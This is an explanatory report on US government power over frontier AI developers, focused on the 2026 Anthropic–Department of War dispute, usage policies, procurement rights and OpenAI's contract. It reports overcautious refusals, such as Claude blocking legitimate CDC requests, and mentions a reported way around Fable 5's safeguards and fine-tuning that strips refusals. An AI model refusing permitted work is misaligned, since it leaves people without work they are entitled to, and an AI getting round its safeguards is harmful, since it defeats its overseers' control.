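# Government authority over private AI developers and contractual control of frontier systems

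## Who owns a frontier AI system and who controls it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In the United States, private companies build and own these models and license access on terms they write. The government wants to use the models, especially for defense and intelligence work, and to restrict some of them. In 2026, President Trump also showed interest in public stakes in the companies. When a company and the state disagree about a system, no single rule in American law determines who decides.

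That gap led to a public dispute in early 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the Department of War (the Department of Defense until September 2025) use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department declared the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from certain government systems on security grounds. Two federal courts, applying different statutes, have since reached opposite results.

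Private ownership on this scale is unusual for a strategic technology. *The AI Balance of Power* (Segal) points out that public money drove the early work on nuclear physics, space exploration and the internet. The US government put roughly $3.3 billion into nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025, while US private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The federal figure leaves out military research, so the real gap is somewhat narrower. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes the resulting split, in which states keep strong powers over markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, but a few companies choose what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it.

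### What a developer owns

The central asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. Other assets include the code for training and serving the model, and trade secrets such as how the company selects data and which training methods failed. The law protects a trade secret only while it stays secret, so a developer has a reason to resist inspection even by a friendly government.

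Then there are the computing contracts. Developers rent much of their hardware, and the sums are enormous: Anthropic's amended stock-market filing disclosed $895.4 billion in computing commitments, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. These contracts secure a scarce input and also tie the developer to its suppliers, some of which are its investors too. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, counts $8 billion that Amazon committed to Anthropic and about $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI, and treats the dependence on their cloud services as a condition of the developers' existence. (Grogan's wider thesis, that frontier models had turned into cheap commodities by early 2026, fits poorly with the $17 billion in revenue Anthropic took in that year's third quarter.)

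A government could buy a large economic stake in a developer like Anthropic and gain almost no say over when the next model comes out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling stock to the public, describes a share structure that separates economic claims from votes. Ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each. Class N shares, which mostly belong to strategic business partners, carry no votes except where the law requires them. Through a company of their own, the seven co-founders hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. A trust whose members have no financial interest elects the majority of the board.

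### Why ownership and control come apart

Owning a frontier AI system means holding legal title to its weights, code and trade secrets, while controlling it means being able to decide what is done with it and enforce that decision. The military's use of Claude shows how widely ownership and control can diverge.

Anthropic owned the model throughout, but the department could run it every day. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once the model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The customer promised by contract to follow Anthropic's usage policy, which rules out certain uses, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce that promise.

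A developer shapes a model's behavior through training before delivery, and the effect lasts even after the developer has lost all access to the model. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude itself, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A customer who wants different behavior needs a different model, or at least the right and the skill to retrain the existing one.

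### Six decision rights

"Control" is too imprecise a term for disputes like this one, and "nationalization" is even less precise. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides nationalization into custody of the system, authority over release, control of access, and ultimate decision rights. The division below is slightly finer, with six decision rights that cover most of what companies and governments have fought over. A decision right is the recognized power to settle one question about a system.

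| Decision right | Question | Default holder in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | What may a customer do with the model? | The developer, through its usage policy |
| Changes and shut-off | Who may alter, replace or switch off a running model? | The developer on its own servers; the operator of the system where a copy ran elsewhere |
| Choice of customers | Who may buy access? | The developer, along with cloud companies that resold its models |
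| Release date | When does a new model go out? | The developer |
| Access by foreigners | May people and firms from other countries use it? | The developer, within export and sanctions law |
| Ownership | Who holds the model and the company? | Founders, employees and private shareholders |

Developers held most of these rights under ordinary property and contract law because no more specific law overrode it. The federal government had taken one step toward control over releases in 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supply for national defense. The order required developers of powerful models to report safety-test results and large computing clusters, but it did not let officials block a release. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

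As a customer, the government could choose another vendor, and it controlled who could do classified work. Anthropic got its facility security clearance only after 18 months of vetting. But the power to refuse to buy a model is different from the power to decide what the model may do. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) traces the trouble of 2026 to this difference, because a private model was so useful to the military that officials saw its maker's safety limits as limits on the state.

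### From the developer to the government user

Soldiers and analysts rarely deal with the developer. They usually get the model through a cloud provider, a prime contractor, or both. A prime contractor contracts directly with the government and may pass contract terms down to its own suppliers.

The cloud provider matters because agencies need approved computers for government data. The main approval scheme for cloud services is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). According to Anthropic's *Claude for government*, the company's own programming interface lacks FedRAMP approval, so agencies that need it use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service or Google's Vertex. Amazon authorizes each Claude model separately for Bedrock in its government cloud, so a federal office can be left waiting for a new model that is already on sale to the public.

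The prime contractor builds the product that people use. In March 2026 the military was using Claude mainly through the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Anthropic's role in such deployments ends when it hands over the model. Cloud providers and the department then run their own security tests and evaluations before anyone uses the model in operations.

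Anthropic's contract terms reached the department through the companies that ran the platforms. Those companies agreed to a version of Anthropic's usage policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one, and the department's use of Claude depended on those agreements. One of the department's grievances in 2026 also involved an intermediary. It concerned a question about Claude's use in a military operation, which an Anthropic executive had raised with a software vendor instead of the department. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company had no objection to that use.

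A company's place in the supply chain can determine which legal rules apply to it. Justice Department lawyers told the California court that the supply chain designation covered work in which Anthropic was a formal subcontractor. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, it did not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general license to write software for a national security system.

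Cloud providers do more than distribute models, though. When the government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, public reports said Amazon Web Services had warned officials about a way around the model's safeguards. The Cairo Review infers that developers, cloud providers and government may come to share control over release. That is plausible, but a single episode whose facts are disputed and partly classified is weak evidence for it.

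### Hosted models and installed copies

With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers that the developer runs or rents, and users send requests and receive answers over the network. The developer can filter requests, swap in a new version or close an account. Commercial Claude has safeguards of this kind, which monitor for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. In 2025, Claude, a general commercial model, refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had to ask for a change, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

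An installed copy runs on systems that the government or its contractors operate. Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security customers, reached the department this way. It has a limited monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The copy also does not change by itself. Developers train a new model to replace the old one rather than patching it like ordinary software. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war for research and engineering, warned in a March 2026 memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In the California case, the government later backed away from the claim of backdoor access.

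Grogan concludes that a government holding the weights no longer depends on a vendor's policies or finances. The argument concerns open-weight models, which anyone may download. It holds less well for a licensed copy like Claude Gov, because the license still binds a customer that has the technical freedom to ignore it. A customer that falls out with its supplier keeps a working system, but at the pace of recent releases that system is soon behind the best available, so much of the developer's remaining leverage comes from control over the next model. The department drew a practical lesson and announced in June 2026 that it would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider", Fortune (2026) reported.

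### The means a state can use

A government that wants a decision right it does not have can try five things:

- Buying on terms: it makes the power it wants a condition of the purchase.
- Excluding: it stops buying from a developer and keeps the developer's products out of its contractors' work.
- Compelling: it orders a company to supply a product, for example under the Defense Production Act.
- Restricting release: it delays a launch or closes a model to some users, such as foreigners.
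- Owning: it acquires shares, a whole company or the model itself.

Officials can use several such measures at once. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude within three days. If it refused, the department would exclude the company, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Some analysts use the term "soft nationalization" for the slow accumulation of such measures without formal ownership. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns investors of "significant reputational harm" from the Pentagon dispute however the litigation ends.

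Each of these means needs a legal instrument, and the instruments differ in whom they bind.

A statute is a law that Congress passes. It binds companies, agencies and the president, and it usually attaches conditions to the powers it grants. For example, under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, one of the two supply chain laws in the Anthropic dispute, an agency head must find in writing that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

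An executive order is a formal instruction from the president to the executive branch. It must rest on a statute or the president's constitutional powers, and the next president can withdraw it. The June 2026 order on frontier models created a voluntary 30-day process for giving the government access to models before release and rejected a licensing system. Presidents can also instruct agencies less formally. On February 27, Trump told agencies in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology, and agencies began to obey the same day.

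An agency directive comes from the head of a department and binds its staff. It reaches a private company only through a contract or a power that a statute gives the agency. Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026 told officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. His post of February 27 forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the statute he relied on did not authorize this.

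A contract clause binds only those who agree to it. A developer can reject the clause and lose the sale. If it signs, the ordinary remedies for a breach are termination and a claim for damages, which may be of little help to either side once a model is in use in a war.

### Chronology, 2024 to 2026

Most of the appeals court dates below come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's running case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

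- 2024: The Department of Defense begins using Claude in connection with military operations, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).
- November 2024: Palantir and Anthropic announce a partnership to bring Claude to the government through Amazon Web Services, as FedScoop later recounted.
- March 2025: The department starts using Claude Gov through partner platforms.
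- June 2025: Anthropic announces Claude Gov publicly.
- July 2025: The department awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.
- Fall 2025: The department asks Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions.
- January 9, 2026: Hegseth orders the "any lawful use" term into AI contracts.
- February 27, 2026: Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the supply chain designation.
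- March 4, 2026: Anthropic receives formal notice of the designation.
- March 9, 2026: Anthropic challenges it in two federal courts.
- March 2026: The California court temporarily blocks the government's measures.
- April 7, 2026: Anthropic announces a program to deploy its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity, with access for selected partners.
- April 8, 2026: The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the designation before it.
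- June 2026: Trump issues the executive order on frontier models.
- June 2026: The government temporarily restricts access to Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.
- August 27, 2026: The California court rules largely for Anthropic.
- September 25, 2026: A divided D.C. Circuit panel upholds the designation under the other statute.
- October 13, 2026: Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.
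- October 26, 2026: Anthropic publishes its prospectus.
- November 17, 2026: The company updates its October filing with Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).
- December 2026: The month opens with no known decision on rehearing; the request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would take the case.

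## How contracts limit what a government may do with a model

In early 2026, a military analyst using Claude on a classified network could encounter Anthropic's limits in two ways. Claude might refuse a request because of how Anthropic had trained it, or it might comply with a request that breached Anthropic's agreement with the company that ran the platform. The negotiations of 2025 and 2026 were about that agreement, although some of the judges who later heard the case worried just as much about the refusals.

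### Training, safeguards and the usage policy

The commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training, automatic safeguards and a usage policy. Not all of them carried over to Claude Gov.

Anthropic has trained Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow a document it calls a constitution. In evidence before the D.C. Circuit, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, described the content as "a set of normative principles", such as respecting privacy and political freedom and balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. No customer can get a complete list of what Claude will refuse, because principles this general have to cover cases that nobody wrote down. Anthropic also gave Claude Gov this kind of training, but adjusted it for the model's users. When the company announced the Claude Gov models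 in June 2025, it told customers that they refuse less often when handling classified material.

Automatic safeguards are separate software that checks activity while people use the model. Claude Gov mostly lacks them, since its risk monitor only keeps a record.

Under Anthropic's usage policy, customers promise to avoid certain "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready", in the words of *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). By January 2026, the version for the department's platforms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The D.C. Circuit gave an example of what autonomy could mean here, in which Claude identifies a military target, determines that the criteria for an attack apply, and launches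 the strike.

A developer can enforce a usage policy by technical means only if it can see how people use the model and act on what it sees. Anthropic can do both with commercial Claude but could do neither on the department's networks. For that reason, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic would have learned of a breach only if someone told it, such as a user, a platform company, an official or a reporter. Any legal claim would probably have started with the platform companies because they had agreed to the policy, and they were also Anthropic's business partners.

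Training could in principle help enforce a contract's limits, but it is poorly suited to enforcing a ban on mass surveillance. Suppose an analyst asks Claude to combine phone location records with a list of names. The task looks much the same whether the names belong to foreign intelligence officers or to people who attended a protest in Ohio, and the model has no information beyond what the analyst typed. Refusals can also block legitimate work, as they did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

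### What the government receives with a license

Anthropic's terms could reach the department at all because of the way the government buys software. Federal purchasing rules sort software and technical information by whether the vendor sells it on the open market and by who paid to develop it. The military's version of these rules is the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, and in simplified form its categories look like this:

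| What the government buys | Rights it normally gets | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | The vendor's ordinary license | Whatever the license allows, unless a term conflicts with federal procurement law |
| Custom software that the vendor paid to develop | Restricted rights | Run it on one computer at a time, keep backups and modify it, but share it with contractors only for narrow purposes |
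| Technical data about an item that the vendor paid to develop | Limited rights | Use the data inside the government, and release it outside only in a few cases, such as emergency repairs |
| Custom software or data with mixed funding | Government purpose rights | Use and share it for government work, normally for five years, after which the rights become unlimited |
| Custom software or data that the government paid to develop | Unlimited rights | Use, change and share it for any purpose |

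A frontier model that a company also sells to businesses is probably commercial software, so the government would get it under the developer's license. If the government had paid for all of the model's development, it would have the right to use the model for any purpose, and a usage policy could restrict little. But the rules do not require the department to accept a commercial license that doesn't meet its needs. It can negotiate different terms or go to another vendor.

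The department can also buy research and prototypes outside these categories, through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most procurement regulations and let the parties negotiate software rights. Anthropic announced its July 2025 award as an agreement of this type.

The department has long cared about such rights for reasons unrelated to AI. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* cites a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office, the auditing arm of Congress. The auditors found that the Army and the Air Force had too few rights to the technical data for several systems, including the C-17 transport aircraft and the F-22 fighter, which limited how the services could maintain them. When only the original manufacturer can repair or improve a system, the military cannot seek competing bids.

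In August 2025 the department applied the lesson to AI in guidance that required its contracting officers to secure the rights needed to use, maintain, repair and upgrade a system throughout its life. The standard rights to operate and maintain equipment do not usually cover upgrades, and an AI system that nobody can upgrade may soon be inadequate against new threats. Trope argues that the department set out a coherent strategy and then undermined it within months by threatening and punishing Anthropic. The argument has some merit, but rights to repair a model are separate from rights to use it. A customer can hold every right it needs to maintain and upgrade a model and still have promised not to use it for surveillance.

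### Weights, a fine-tuned version and outputs

The categories are easier to follow with a few invented cases.

If the department wants to install the weights of a general model on a classified network, the developer's commercial license governs, because the developer paid for the training and sells similar models to businesses. Whether the department may copy the weights to a second network, give them to another contractor or keep running them after the contract ends depends on what it negotiated. If the developer had instead paid for a custom model that it sold to nobody else, the department would get restricted rights and could modify the model without the developer's permission. The one-computer rule would be hard to apply, though, because a frontier model runs on many processors at once. If the department had paid for the entire training run, it could give the weights to a direct competitor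 of the developer.

It is unclear whether weights count as software under these rules. The definitions cover programs, meaning instructions that make a computer do something, and treat databases separately. Weights are numbers that do nothing until a program uses them. A careful contract would therefore name the weights and specify the government's rights in them. It would also require the developer to deliver them, because broad rights in a file are of little use if it stays on the developer's servers.

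Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Suppose the department pays a contractor $5 million to fine-tune its licensed model on classified damage reports, so that the model writes better assessments of air strikes. Some methods leave the original weights alone and store the changes in a small separate file called an adapter. Under the regulations, the government's rights depend on who funded the smallest part that can practically be separated, so it would have a good claim to unlimited rights in the adapter. But it could not use the adapter without the base model, which the developer still licenses on its own terms.

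Other fine-tuning methods change all the weights slightly, so the changes can't be separated from the original model, and private money paid for nearly everything valuable in the result. Unless the license permits such retraining and settles who controls the new version, both sides can reasonably claim it. Fine-tuning can also remove refusals that a customer dislikes. A department with its own copy of the weights might be able to do this without the developer's help, but the usage policy would still bind it.

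If a department uses a model to draft an intelligence summary, it can generally print the summary, send it to allies or load it into another program. Developers' commercial terms generally give outputs to the customer, and when a contractor first produces a report under a federal contract, the government normally gets unlimited rights in it. American copyright law also offers the text little protection, because it covers neither works of the federal government nor writing without a human author. But owning the summary does not excuse how the department got it. If the model had compiled it by sifting through the movements of millions of Americans, the request would still have broken the usage policy.

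### The negotiation, July 2025 to February 2026

The two restrictions at the center of the dispute dated from the Biden administration. Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI action plan, told EconTalk (2026) that the department first approached Anthropic about classified work in the summer of 2024 and accepted a wide variety of usage restrictions, including these two. Ball had left the government by the time of the dispute, and the D.C. Circuit's docket lists him on a brief supporting Anthropic.

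According to Ball, the July 2025 agreement, worth up to $200 million, expanded the earlier deal on very similar terms. If so, officials under both presidents had agreed to the limits. Despite the limits, the department had also given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, that June, authorized Claude for sensitive unclassified work.

The dispute began in the fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a clause that would let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". According to Ball, the demand came from Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who had reviewed the contracts and decided that the department could not accept the restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass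 surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

From December 4, Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language. Michael later testified in a written declaration that, at a meeting that same day, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two bans. In his March memorandum, he described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

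Amodei defended the proposed limits on technical grounds in an email on January 15, 2026, six days after Hegseth's order on "any lawful use". Amodei wrote that the limits were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and where they fail, and were not a judgment of the department's expertise in running operations. Amodei also offered more than once to help the department move to another vendor.

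By then the argument was partly public. In January, Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI within democracies, and he discussed the subject in a New York Times interview on February 12. Hegseth said that the department would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

The two men met on February 24. According to an undisputed account by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had plenty of other vendors that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power". He ended with the ultimatum, which expired at 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27.

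Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, saying Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted. He conceded that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and added that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

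### Technical limits and policy limits

In *Clawed*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball considers whether Anthropic was describing its product or setting military policy. He compares two terms that the maker of a fighter jet might put in a contract. The first concerns what the jet is fit for. The maker has not certified it above a certain altitude, and a pilot who flies higher breaches the warranty. The second restricts what the buyer may do with the jet by prohibiting flight above that altitude.

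Ball thinks that the military should probably not agree to bans of this kind and that companies should not ask for them. But he also points out that defense contracts routinely restrict use, for example by barring the military from using communications equipment such as Starlink in certain countries. Such a restriction looks much more like a ban than a certificate, so policy limits are less unusual in defense contracting than the jet comparison suggests. Ball found the department's own phrase, "all lawful uses," odd. He told EconTalk that a contract for a missile does not give the buyer permission for all lawful uses.

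Ball's two terms differ in what happens when the buyer ignores them. A buyer who flies a jet higher than it is certified to fly takes on the risk and loses a claim against the maker, while a buyer who breaks a ban has wronged the maker. By this test, both of Anthropic's limits were bans, because the usage policy prohibited the uses outright. The company could instead have written that it did not vouch for Claude in autonomous weapons and let the department decide whether to use it that way.

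Anthropic's reasons for the weapons ban were largely technical. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. As Ball notes, it did not oppose such weapons permanently. This objection should no longer apply once the model is good enough, and test results can show whether it is. But it is hard to settle who should judge those results. Anthropic knows how the model was trained and how it commonly fails, while the department runs its own tests of each new model and knows the missions. With a certificate, the buyer makes the final judgment, which Anthropic wanted to keep for itself.

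There is a case for letting a developer restrict the use of its model in autonomous weapons, rather than relying on a warranty. A warranty works well when the buyer bears the loss, as an air force does when it loses a jet. It gives nothing to the people an autonomous weapon kills by mistake, because they have no contract with anyone. The counterargument is that armed forces already answer for their weapons under the law of war and to elected officials, whereas a software company answers mainly to its owners. Still, limiting the government to "lawful" uses was a weak safeguard, because no American statute banned autonomous weapons. A 2023 Defense Department directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the department can rewrite its own directives.

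The surveillance ban was mostly a policy limit. Anthropic mainly argued that AI makes possible a kind of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that a more reliable model would make this problem worse. The ban also had a technical basis, since Anthropic worried about Claude "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

Ball identifies a gap in the law. Weather apps and other software sell their users' location data. The government can buy this data, along with records of web use and commercial satellite images, and combine them to learn a great deal about one person. Many areas of national security law don't treat this as surveillance, because the data is for sale. Until now, analysts have had time to do this only for important targets, which protected everyone else. Software that can do an analyst's work removes that limit.

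This is why the two sides could argue without addressing each other's point. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports a February statement by Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If "mass surveillance" has its legal meaning, Parnell could be right and the department could still run purchased data on millions of people through Claude. Anthropic was objecting to that practice, so a promise to obey the law could not satisfy it.

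Anthropic also weakened its own technical argument by telling the court in the California case that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A company may refuse to sell its product because of its values, but that reason does not concern what the product can do.

### The department's fear of a veto

Ball reports two concerns behind the administration's change of mind. The first was that Anthropic might withdraw Claude during an operation. The second was that Anthropic's terms might reach the department through another contractor's product, so that the military came to depend on Claude without having agreed to the limits itself.

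The department faced less risk of Anthropic withdrawing than its officials suggested. Anthropic could not switch off an installed copy, and ordinary federal contracts make it hard for a contractor to withdraw. Their disputes clause requires the contractor to keep working diligently until the dispute is over, a duty that Trope notes is rare in commercial contracts. A company that stops work is probably in serious breach. It also damages its record, because contracting officers rate each contractor at least once a year and other officials consult the ratings before awarding new work.

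Trope's example is Google, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage for the military's Project Maven. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter that asked the company to cancel the project. Google's managers declined, probably because the contract gave them no right to cancel, but they later chose not to seek follow-on contracts. Google went on to win other defense and intelligence work. A vendor that objects can leave when its contract ends, which gives the military time to find a replacement.

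The concern about subcontractors is better founded. The disputes clause binds the company that signed the federal contract, and a subcontractor has the same duty only if its own contract includes it. An "other transaction" agreement might leave the clause out. A duty to finish existing work also does not oblige a developer to supply its next model. The department could have closed most of these gaps by asking for a guaranteed period of continued service, without requiring Anthropic to permit every lawful use. It had a good chance of getting that guarantee because Amodei was already offering to help with a transition.

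The department's strongest argument concerns having to call the vendor for an exception. Commanders can plan around a fixed ban, but if the vendor can grant exceptions case by case, someone in the middle of an operation may be waiting for a company executive to answer the phone. An officer under fire would be right to dislike this arrangement, even though the offer of exceptions logically gives the customer more freedom than a fixed ban. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, raises the same concern more generally in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the military faces "operational uncertainty" when the vendor of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses.

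Vague wording adds to the uncertainty, since somebody has to decide whether a given project amounts to mass surveillance. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to a dispute over whether the bans covered an overseas operation already under way, and said the dispute had left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed. The department's own wording, "all lawful uses", was hardly more precise. Ball reads it to mean that the administration decides what is lawful and carries on until a court stops it.

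Judges on the same court worried about the model as well as the contract. At the oral argument in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas said that Claude was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Their remarks also support Anthropic's reason for the weapons ban. If Claude is too unpredictable for the military to trust its supplier, it is also too unpredictable to choose targets by itself. Dropping the two bans from the contract would not have made Claude more predictable, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model.

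Ball doubts that anyone could write the line between technical and policy limits into a statute, but his own remedies depend on that line. He suggests that the department could have advised its contractors to accept technical limits from subcontractors and refuse policy limits, or written a new procurement clause to that effect for classified AI systems. An official applying such a clause would have had to decide whether Anthropic's weapons ban was a technical or a policy limit, since it took the form of a prohibition but had a technical reason.

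Careful drafting could have settled that half of the dispute. If the ban lapsed once a model passed tests both sides had agreed on, it would work much like Ball's flight certificate. No test could have resolved the dispute over the surveillance ban, because Anthropic objected to what the law allows. Even if the department had accepted that ban, it would have bound only users of Claude, and officials could still have analyzed the same purchased data with another company's model.

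## The government's own contract terms for AI

While Anthropic and the Department of War were still exchanging drafts, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered new contract terms for all of the department's AI suppliers. In his AI strategy memorandum of January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026), he told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to all the department's contracts for AI services. It is unclear whether the under secretary met that deadline.

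A standard clause strengthens the buyer because negotiators can't change it on their own. Before the memorandum, officials could agree to limits that suited a particular model, as they had with Anthropic. Afterward, they would need their superiors' permission to depart from the standard wording, and a developer had to accept the clause or lose the sale. Refusing is also riskier when rivals sell comparable models, because the developer loses the business to those that accept the clause.

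Hegseth also told program managers to insist on modular interfaces, so that a third party can replace one component without the prime contractor's help. Defense One (2026) described open architecture as generally favorable to startups. Modular interfaces also make any single model easier to drop. But Hegseth wanted the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this "a primary procurement criterion", which helps the leading developers. A buyer with this requirement cannot easily drop the company that has just released the best model.

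### What OpenAI and others agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on February 27, the day President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI quoted parts of the contract the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and published an addition on March 2.

The contract lets the department use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", with some limits. Most of the original limits restate existing rules. For example, the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so this limit has no effect unless another rule already requires human control.

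OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes cannot loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons by date in a sentence about testing, but the sentence about human control has no date. The missing date could matter, because in June Trump told Hegseth to update that directive within 90 days.

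OpenAI relies more on technology than on contract wording. By its own account, its models run only in the cloud, and it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", which includes software that checks how people use the models. OpenAI staff with security clearances also work with the government. These arrangements let the company check whether the department respects the limits, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. But the contract language OpenAI published does not include the clauses on hosting, safeguards or staff, so outsiders cannot tell how firmly they bind the department.

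Cloud hosting does not rule out fully autonomous weapons, because a model in a data center could still pick a target and send the launch order over a network. OpenAI argues the opposite, on the grounds that these weapons would need a model on an "edge" device, such as a computer aboard a drone. That is true of a drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its radio link, but not of every such weapon.

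Neither company's full agreement is public. The comparison below uses OpenAI's own excerpts and description of its agreement and, for Anthropic, the findings of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

| | OpenAI, as of March 2026 | Anthropic, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | All lawful purposes, within the named limits | Uses allowed by a special usage policy, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations |
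| Named prohibitions | Intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data; directing autonomous weapons, or making other high-stakes decisions, where the rules require a human | Mass surveillance of Americans; lethal autonomous warfare |
| Safeguards the company keeps | Cloud hosting, its own safety software, cleared staff | Training before delivery, with no access afterward |
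| Remedy for breach | Termination, according to OpenAI | A contract claim, probably through the platform companies |

Much less is public about the military contracts of Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Neither contract's text appears to be public, so the permitted uses, safeguards and remedies are unknown. Google's Gemini was the first model on the department's GenAI.mil platform, and Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes a plan to integrate xAI's Grok across classified and unclassified networks. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other vendors had never raised its concerns. If he meant Google and xAI, they had probably accepted the department's wording or something close to it, but he made the claim while bargaining with Anthropic, their competitor.

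OpenAI says it asked the department to offer the terms OpenAI had negotiated to every AI company. If the department did, those limits could spread through the industry much like Hegseth's standard clause.

### A surveillance case that divides the contracts

The AI news site The Decoder called the phrase "all lawful purposes" the sticking point in OpenAI's deal. An invented case shows why.

The security office at a military base buys a year of phone location data for the surrounding county from a data broker. An analyst asks a model to find every phone that has repeatedly stopped near the fence, determine where its owner lives and works, and write a short profile of each person. The model produces 6,000 profiles, nearly all of commuters, dog walkers and customers of the gas station across the road.

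The legality of this is disputed. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location records from a phone company. It did not decide whether the government needs one to buy similar data on the open market. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator's office that it did not read the decision as requiring a warrant to buy such data. The department's internal rules on collecting information about Americans might restrict the search, but the department writes and interprets those rules.

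Under an "any lawful use" term, the department's lawyers could approve the search, and the developer could object under the contract only if it could show that the search was unlawful. A court might decide whether the search was lawful years later, if a resident found out about the profiles and had the right to sue.

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance of Americans would give the opposite result. The company would only have to show that profiling 6,000 local residents is mass surveillance, which is hard to deny. It would not have to prove that the search was illegal.

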